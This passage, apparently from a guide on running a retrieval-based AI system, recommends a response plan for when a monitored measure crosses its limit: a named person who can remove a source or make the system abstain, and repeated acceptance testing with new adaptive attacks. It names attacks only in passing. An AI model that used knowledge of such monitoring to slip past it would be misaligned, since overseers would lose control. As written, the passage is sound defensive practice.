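The developer also needs to decide in advance what to do when a measure crosses its limit. A participant in one workshop described by Rao and colleagues complained that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. A simple plan is to name someone who can remove a source or make the system abstain on the affected topic the same day, and to repeat the acceptance test with new adaptive attacks whenever the model, search engine or list of sources changes.
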